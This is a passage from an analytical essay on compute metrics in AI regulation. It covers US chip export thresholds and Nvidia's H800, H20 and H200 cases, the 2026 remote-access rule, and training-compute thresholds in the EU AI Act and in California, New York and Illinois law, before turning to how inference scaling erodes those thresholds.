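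APP still applies to whole computers, but it works badly for AI hardware. It ignores arithmetic below 64 bits, so a chip that only does 8-bit arithmetic scores zero. Nvidia's GB300 rack would score about a twenty-ninth as much as the GB200 it replaced, even though it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

### The 2022 rule and the H800

The bureau introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its trillions of operations per second multiplied by their bit length, an early version of TPP, came to 4,800 or more, and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The second condition concerned large training runs, which need fast links between chips.

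Nvidia's H800 was an H100 with slower links, at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Its TPP under the later formula was still 15,832, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it freely because its links were too slow to meet the second condition.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. To cope with the slow links, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Its reported MFU of about 40% looks close to what Meta achieved on H100s, although DeepSeek's use of the 16-bit peak makes the figure higher. So the slower links probably made training less efficient, but they didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a leading model.

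The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided the rule was too weak before V3 appeared. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said it was tightening the limits because some chips below them "were still useful for training advanced AI" with military applications.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

The October 2023 rule removed the condition on links. (Confusingly, the bureau told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping this condition, but the new thresholds don't include it.) In its place came TPP and performance density:

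| TPP | Performance density | Control on data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Strict |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Strict |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lighter |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lighter |

Under the lighter control, exporters could ship to China after notifying the bureau and waiting out a 25-day review.

If the rules limited only TPP, makers could get around them by selling more, smaller chips. The density limits address this. A 200 mm² chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 10 and falls under the strict control, although its TPP is far below 4,800. A maker could still sell a chip with a TPP of almost 4,800 without restriction if its density was below 1.6. But that chip would need about 3,000 mm² of silicon, nearly four times the area of an H100, making it expensive for its speed.

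The rule also depends on what a chip is for. Chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was slightly above that, so the company released a version for China, the 4090 D, with 11% fewer cores.

For data centres it designed the H20. With an 8-bit peak of 296 TFLOP/s, the H20 has

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

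The relevant limits were 2,400 and 3.2, and the H20 was just below both, so it needed no licence. Its arithmetic speed was 85% lower than the H100's. But the 2023 rule didn't limit links or memory, so Nvidia restored the links to 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 96 GB of memory, up from 80 GB on the H100, and about 20% more memory bandwidth.

A company training a large model would need six or seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100. But by the decode ceilings above, the H20 is slightly faster at generating text for a single user. The bureau's stated aim in 2023 was to control chips for AI training, and the rule did that fairly well. It restricted inference much less, and inference became more important as developers began to train models to reason at length before answering.

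### Memory enters the rules

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips next to the processor in most AI accelerators. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. It mainly targeted Chinese companies that design their own accelerators and need to buy the memory. It didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

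That changed in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the government told the company it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed H20 sales.

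Twenty security experts and former officials objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that July, arguing that Nvidia had designed the H20 to get around the thresholds and that the chip was very good at inference. Both points are hard to dispute, given its specifications. Nvidia's main defence was that a ban would push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. The H20's TPP was 2,368 throughout, so the measure played no part in either decision.

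### January 2026: two limits at once

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

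| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and its TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP. Officials seem to have decided which chips to allow and then chosen numbers to fit. The new policy is far more permissive than the old one. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier.

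Some summaries of the rule wrongly join the limits with "or" instead of "and". Suppose a company built a chip like the H20, with a TPP of 2,300 and a memory bandwidth of 10,000 GB/s. Its low TPP would be enough to qualify it if the rule said "or", but it doesn't qualify under the actual rule. If it needs a licence, officials will presume they should refuse.

The definition of memory bandwidth covers every kind of working memory the processor uses, so a chip with 6,000 GB/s from high-bandwidth memory and 600 GB/s from cheaper memory would be over the limit. The only exception is memory that the processor reaches over its links to other chips, if the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could in principle move some memory onto those links. But officials would still see the interconnect figure in the application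 and could refuse the licence.

### What applicants disclose

An applicant must report a chip's TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with it, and its peak power at maximum TPP. They must also explain any changes to the specifications since launch. With these figures, but not with TPP alone, an official could draw the chip's roofline, calculate how fast it can generate text for one user, and estimate how many users its memory can support.

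The list is still much shorter than the disclosure for a storage benchmark such as SPC-1, which includes the workload, the response time at several loads and the price. An export application contains no measured speed on any AI model, so two chips with the same five numbers would look identical even if one had much better software. Leaving software out is reasonable for an export rule, because the buyer can improve it after the sale.

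Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm the specifications. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and have no financial stake in the exporter or the customer. It may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. This resembles the audit of an SPC-1 result, except that the auditor checks that a storage vendor hasn't overstated its system's performance, while the laboratory checks that an exporter hasn't understated its chip's performance to qualify.

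Proving that a chip's TPP is below a limit is harder. A chip with a true TPP of 25,000 that reaches 80% of its peak in a matrix multiplication test would appear to have a TPP of 20,000 and pass. The laboratory therefore also needs to examine the design, for example by counting the active arithmetic units and checking the maximum clock speed. The rule specifies who may do the testing but not how they must do it.

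A manufacturer might also limit a chip with software that the buyer later removes. Under the 2006 guide, exporters rated a computer as shipped, even if the manufacturer could unlock more speed for a fee. They recalculated the rating after an upgrade. This method works only if the manufacturer controls the upgrade. In October 2026, TechPowerUp reported that hobbyists had raised the compute performance of older Nvidia gaming cards by up to a factor of two.

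Some of the rule's other conditions have nothing to do with speed. The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The company's shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. The rule expresses this cap in total TPP, but every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, so in practice it limits the number of chips.

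### November 2026: one number for a data centre

All these rules concerned shipments. Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A new rule narrows this exception. The bureau says the aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

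The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, summed over all the chips involved.

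For the H100 and the H200 alike,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The same calculation for other chips gives:

| Chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Their total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 2,539 |
| H200 | 758 | 3,638 |
| MI325X | About 574 | 3,444 |
| B200 | About 334 | 2,672 |

The 758 H200s have 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory than the 758 H100s. In the batching example above, one H100 could serve seven users at about the same speed as one H200 serving 32. A Chinese company renting chips up to the limit could therefore serve about 5,300 users with H100s or 24,000 with H200s. The gap would be smaller if the provider spread the model over several chips, since each H100 would then have more room for users. The official aim is to limit computing power for "training or running" advanced models, but aggregate TPP describes only training well.

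The H20 is a more extreme case. It would take 5,068 H20s to pass 12,000,000, and together they would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 758 H100s. But the rule covers only chips above the thresholds in the older regulations, and the H20 is below those, so a data centre full of H20s appears to be outside the rule.

The threshold also applies to the rate of computation, not the total amount. A customer could rent 757 H100s for a year without passing it. At an MFU of 40%, those chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than it took to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A customer who rented ten times as many chips for two weeks would be far over the threshold but would perform less than half as many operations.

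Newer chips may also raise questions of definition. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has an aggregate TPP of about 10 million at Nvidia's 4-bit training rate and about 14 million at its 4-bit inference rate. A single rack would pass the threshold only if the bureau accepted the inference figure as a dense rate.

Operators can't avoid the rule simply by dividing chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A customer might still rent 700 H100s in each of ten separate centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to communicate constantly, but well for inference, where a few chips can answer a request on their own. However, the customer would have to divide its requests among the centres, and officials might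 decide that this links them. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up centres to be important topics in the public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027.

The rule takes the workload into account in one respect, by exempting commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. According to TechPowerUp, anything that generates text, images, video or code doesn't qualify. The exemption therefore covers 10,000 H100s used for product recommendations but not 758 used to generate code. This distinction is sensible, but nobody can check it on a data sheet, so the operator has to know what its customers are doing.

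The bureau had used aggregate TPP before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The same rule made an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repeals it. The new threshold is less than half the old limit for small orders, though it applies to different transactions.

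### The case for TPP

According to the 2006 guide, the bureau required a rating to be a single number that was easy to calculate, independent of software, and open to government audit. APP met these requirements, but the bureau accepted that no simple measure could account for differences between applications, and it described APP as a "not to exceed" value.

TPP has the same advantages. An exporter can usually calculate it from a published data sheet in a minute, and an official can repeat the calculation. Its predecessor in the 2022 rule was less clear. Companies, which can be prosecuted for a mistake, complained that the bureau hadn't defined an "operation" and that there were several ways to do the calculation. The bureau responded in 2023 with a more precise formula.

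A benchmark would describe a chip's usefulness better than its peak rate does, but exporters would have a reason to score badly on it. They could use slow software or choose a model that suits the chip poorly. A chip could also become illegal to export just because somebody wrote a better program for it. Peak rates don't have these problems, so they are much more suitable for export control than for choosing what to buy.

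These arguments support using data-sheet numbers, but not using only one. Memory bandwidth is on the data sheet too, and the January rule uses it. The best reason for a single number in the November rule is that officials need to add up different kinds of chips, but they could add up memory bandwidth in the same way. If the rule also had a limit of 2,539 TB/s, the combined memory bandwidth of 758 H100s, a customer could rent only 528 H200s without a licence. Data-centre operators would have to do one more sum, and most of them already know the figures.

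### Whether more numbers help

Whether adding a number to an export rule only moves the loophole depends on how the rule combines that number with the others. Nvidia slowed the links in the H800 when the rule limited links, and restored them in the H20 when the rule limited arithmetic.

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it was above both the throughput limit and the link-speed limit. The second limit made the rule weaker, because Nvidia could stay under whichever limit was easier to meet, and it chose to reduce link speed. The density limits added in 2023 made the rule stronger, because they covered chips that the TPP limit alone would have missed. In January 2026 a chip had to be below both the TPP limit and the memory limit to qualify for the easier review, which made the rule stricter than a TPP limit alone would have been.

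A stricter rule like this still leaves gaps wherever it sets no limit, as the H20 showed with memory. Each added limit makes a redesigned chip less useful to the buyer but gives exporters and officials more work. Limiting memory bandwidth seems worth the extra work because bandwidth is important for inference. A limit on peak power would probably help much less.

The January rule also discourages redesign without using any performance figure. According to its summary, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States. The 50% cap is based on American sales, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China. Nvidia therefore could not use this policy to export another China-only chip like the H20.

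The rules also have gaps unrelated to how the bureau measures chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, that is around a million chips, or more than a thousand times the November threshold. The estimate is uncertain because they rely partly on trade statistics, which also include ordinary servers, and because they sell data on the chip industry. They also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

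To address smuggling, the November rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). By early December, Nanos and colleagues were citing press reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

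## Training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and California law

Export rules apply to chips, while several other laws apply to the models trained on them. These laws mostly set thresholds on the total number of operations used in training, not on operations per second. The developer of a model above the threshold has extra duties, such as assessing catastrophic risks and reporting serious incidents.

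### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this presumption. The duties have applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that they became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes it out of date. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

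California set a higher threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because this is a definition rather than a presumption, a developer can't escape it by arguing that a model is harmless. New York copied the definition almost word for word when it amended its own law in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and Illinois followed in July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 at the time, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

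President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register in November 2023, also set its threshold at 10^26. The Trump administration revoked it on its first day in office, according to Mondaq. A newer order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has no compute threshold.

| Rule | Training threshold | Other tests | Status |
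|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Rebuttal by the developer, designation by the Commission | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same revenue test | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same revenue test | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 |
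| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Speed of computing clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Classified tests of hacking ability | Voluntary, since June 2026 |

### Totals have no response time

A developer can reach the same total compute with a short run on many chips or a long run on a few. If the data and settings are the same, both runs produce the same model, so a regulator concerned with the model's capabilities has no reason to ask how long training took. The storage engineers' demand for a response time therefore has no direct counterpart in these thresholds.

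In addition to the total, which identified who had done a large training run, the 2023 order used a rate to identify who could do one quickly. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if its theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s in a 16-bit format or half as many in an 8-bit one. A cluster of exactly that speed would need 29 days to do 10^26 operations at an MFU of 40%. A cluster half as fast would not have to be reported, but it could still train a reportable model in two months.

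As with storage benchmarks, a training-compute total should be reported with the workload behind it. How capable a model becomes for a given total depends on the quality of the data, the training algorithm, the number format, whether the developer started from an existing model, and what happens after the main training run.

Some of the rules consider a model's abilities or training data as well as its training compute. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because such models are small and could help someone design a pathogen.

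The number format gets no such adjustment. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, while the export rules multiply by bit length.

### How the Commission counts

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples on both sides. (Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated.)

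| Counts | Doesn't need to count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluating the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new one reuses | Training a parent model used in distillation |
| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |
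| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another.

Developers must estimate total training compute before the main run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold. They must report the total to two significant figures, but an error of up to 30% is acceptable, so the second digit doesn't mean much.

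A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California instead counts any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that a developer applies to an earlier model toward its compute threshold. Cooley notes that this later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run was below it.

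### One model on both sides of 10^25

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, which is 10% below the EU threshold.

The run takes 36 days on 8,192 H100s. A colleague multiplies the chip time by the 16-bit peak, assumes 40% utilization, and gets 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would give 1.26 × 10^25. The guidelines allow both methods, and the formula's result of 9.0 × 10^24 is within 30% of either hardware estimate. The formula is probably closest, since it implies a utilization of about 36%, but an outsider who knew only the number of chips and days couldn't tell which estimate was closest.

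Suppose that one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens are synthetic. The developer generated four trillion tokens with its older model, which has 200 billion parameters, and kept the best quarter. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all four trillion took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run only | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus the synthetic data it kept | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
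| Plus the synthetic data it discarded | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines require the last count if the data is private. If the developer posts the trillion tokens online, the first count seems to apply, which would put the same model below the threshold. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from the rest of the web. That reason makes sense for data that other people posted, but less for data the developer generated itself. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the count under California law would probably be 9.0 × 10^24.

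None of these totals includes the compute used to train the older model. If that model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the highest count in the table.

These ambiguities matter only near the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds it on any reasonable count. The three totals in the table differ by less than a fifth, whereas Hitachi's two IOPS figures differed by a factor of about 15. Models with the same total can also differ greatly in what they can do, which is a larger problem.

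### The case for a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They concede that training compute is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks, so they want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold should lead to notification and closer testing, and the results should determine what safeguards the developer needs.

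For this purpose, total training compute has several advantages. It is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. The company that rents out the chips can check it without learning how the model works. It also tracks the cost of training, so the thresholds leave out small companies. At $2 per chip-hour and an MFU of 40%, 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million, and 10^26 about $140 million.

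Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will generally get a less capable model. IOPS is easier to manipulate, because a storage vendor can get a better number from the same drive by shrinking the test operations.

They would count only the main training run. They say fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total, with 14% in the largest case they knew of, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model. The 1% figure dates from 2024 and may be too low now that developers use more reinforcement learning. But they also cite estimates that work after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a step that adds 1% to the total can do that, counting it hardly makes the total a better guide to capability.

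### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so they are likely to fail. Cohere has a stake in the question because it trains models that such rules could cover, but readers can check the evidence, which is public. For example, the smallest Llama 3 model outperformed Falcon 180B, released a year earlier in 2023, with about a fifth of the training compute. Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens come to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while the Llama model's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens come to 7.2 × 10^23.

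Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. Their reply works for models like Falcon, because if a mediocre model exceeds a threshold, closer tests can show that it is harmless, and little is lost. It doesn't work for a model that is more capable than its training compute suggests, because such a model can fall below the threshold and never get those tests.

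Better algorithms make such models more common. An earlier estimate was that algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) accounts for a factor of about 6,900, or 2.2 per year. Most of that came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the switch helps large training runs more than small ones. One past change is a weak basis for a forecast, but if the rate has continued, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 takes about 9 × 10^23 at the end of 2026.

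This seems to be a reason to lower the threshold, but the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models" is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, which makes the largest runs 64 times bigger after three years. If 10^25 was the right figure at the end of 2023, a threshold that followed the most advanced models would now be 6.4 × 10^26, and one that followed a fixed level of capability would be 9 × 10^23. These differ by a factor of about 700, so one threshold can't track both. For a danger such as help with biological weapons, the fixed level is more relevant, because that help doesn't become safer when better models appear.

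Distillation is even harder to account for with a compute threshold. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning problems with answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model with large-scale reinforcement learning.

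If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (a guess) and DeepSeek trained on each one twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba's original training, on 18 trillion tokens, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek would have needed about 750 times as much fine-tuning compute to reach the Commission's one-third threshold.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the original version of New York's law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, a run like DeepSeek's would cost about $2,000, so the clause would not have covered it. The March 2026 amendment removed the clause.

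### The cost of a miss

A regulator who uses a compute threshold as a filter decides only whether to look more closely, so mistakes in one direction are cheap.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, that examining a model costs $10 million, and that the examination has a 50% chance of preventing the damage. Examining 50 models then costs $500 million, which equals the expected saving if one of them is dangerous. A compute threshold therefore breaks even when 49 of the 50 models it catches are harmless. For a risk like a pandemic, where the damage could be far greater than $1 billion, examining thousands of harmless models to find one dangerous one could be worthwhile.

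The storage argument therefore doesn't rule out using the threshold to choose which models to examine, but it is a much stronger argument against ignoring the models below it. A low advertised IOPS figure is enough to reject a drive, but a low training total isn't an upper limit on what a model can do. Better data, distillation or more computation when the model is in use can make it more capable than the total suggests. In the example above, missing a dangerous model has an expected cost of $500 million, 50 times the cost of examining a harmless one.

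Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but the number of models to examine would rise quickly. At 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, many models with only one or two billion parameters would qualify. Examining a thousand of them would cost $10 billion in this example, and nearly all would be harmless. It seems better to keep the threshold fairly high and give regulators another way to cover the few harmful models below it.

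### What the laws use besides compute

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, benchmark results, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. However, nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, so counting users can't replace a test that works before training.

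The EU also allows exemptions for developers of harmless models. To rebut the presumption, a developer has to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark scores. Promising good safeguards isn't enough, and the duties still apply while the Commission decides. The developer of a large but mediocre model like Falcon would have a good case.

California also sets a revenue threshold. All developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue threshold spares companies that would struggle to afford the work, but it doesn't measure danger. Even a company with billions in revenue has no duties under the law if it used no more than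 9 × 10^25 operations to train any of its models. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation.

SB 53 doesn't let officials designate a model below the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. Those criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, and the legislature would still have to approve any change.

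Under New York's original law, a frontier model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the cost test would have made little difference at first. But as chips became cheaper, such a run would have cost less than $100 million, and the law would have stopped covering it. The amendment dropped the cost test too.

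Illinois has gone furthest in requiring the closer scrutiny that a compute filter is meant to trigger. From 2028, large developers there must hire independent auditors every year. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license such auditors.

The June 2026 executive order relies on capability tests without first filtering models by training compute. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of early access. The tests could catch a small distilled model that every compute threshold would miss, but only if its developer volunteers it. A compute threshold doesn't depend on volunteers, and developers can tell whether they are above it, which they can't do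 when the threshold is classified. The tests also cover only hacking, so they could miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

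## Compute spent after training: what the thresholds leave out

The amount of compute used to train a model is fixed once training ends, but users can still get better answers by using more compute on each question. The same model can therefore be mediocre in one product and excellent in another, even though it falls on the same side of every training-compute threshold in both.

### How a finished model improves

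One method is to let the model reason at greater length before it answers, so that it can split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and start again. Another is to have it attempt the same problem many times and keep the best answer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call these sequential and parallel scaling. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

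1 − 0.99^k

This comes to 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

Somebody still has to pick out the correct attempt. Automatic tests can do this for a computer program, but many tasks have no such check. Users can instead take the most common answer, which helps only if the model is usually right. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues consider a test where each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model is right more than half the time on half of the questions and less than half the time on the other half. More attempts move the score towards 100% with a perfect checker, but towards only 50% with majority voting, because the most common answer to each of the harder questions ends up being wrong. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training if the attempts are scored accurately and the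 task is easy enough.

Better tools help too. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a previously unknown security flaw. The paper calls this a "systems gain". It distinguishes this from an "inference gain", which comes from more computation, and an "asset gain", which comes from something the developer never had, such as classified data. As an example of an inference gain, it cites a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini once it could generate many answers and combine them.

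### Exchange rates

Several researchers have estimated how much extra inference compute makes up for a given reduction in training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that increasing inference compute by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) usually makes up for reducing training compute by about 2. Beyond that, ability tends to level off, except in mathematics and coding, where an increase of 5 to 6 orders of magnitude makes up for a reduction of 3 to 4.

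These figures rest on a 2023 analysis that Villalobos wrote with David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces its results for several techniques. For repeated attempts, the saving depends on the cost of checking:

| Technique | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
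| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 28-fold | 10-fold |

These are the largest trades the analysis found for each technique. Combining techniques can extend the range, but Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates weren't designed to measure savings in training compute.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggests a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Written as a multiplication, it is

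equivalent training compute ≈ training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

A tenfold increase in inference compute is then worth about a fivefold increase in training compute.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on public benchmark results. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The second figure is about 14 times the first, a gap of 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4, which would fit Ord's rule almost exactly. The gap in computation is probably smaller still, because a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs less arithmetic per token. If this result is typical,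 making up for less training takes less inference compute than Ord's rule suggests. However, this is one score on one test, and the training totals of many of the models are estimates.

### A model at a tenth of the EU threshold

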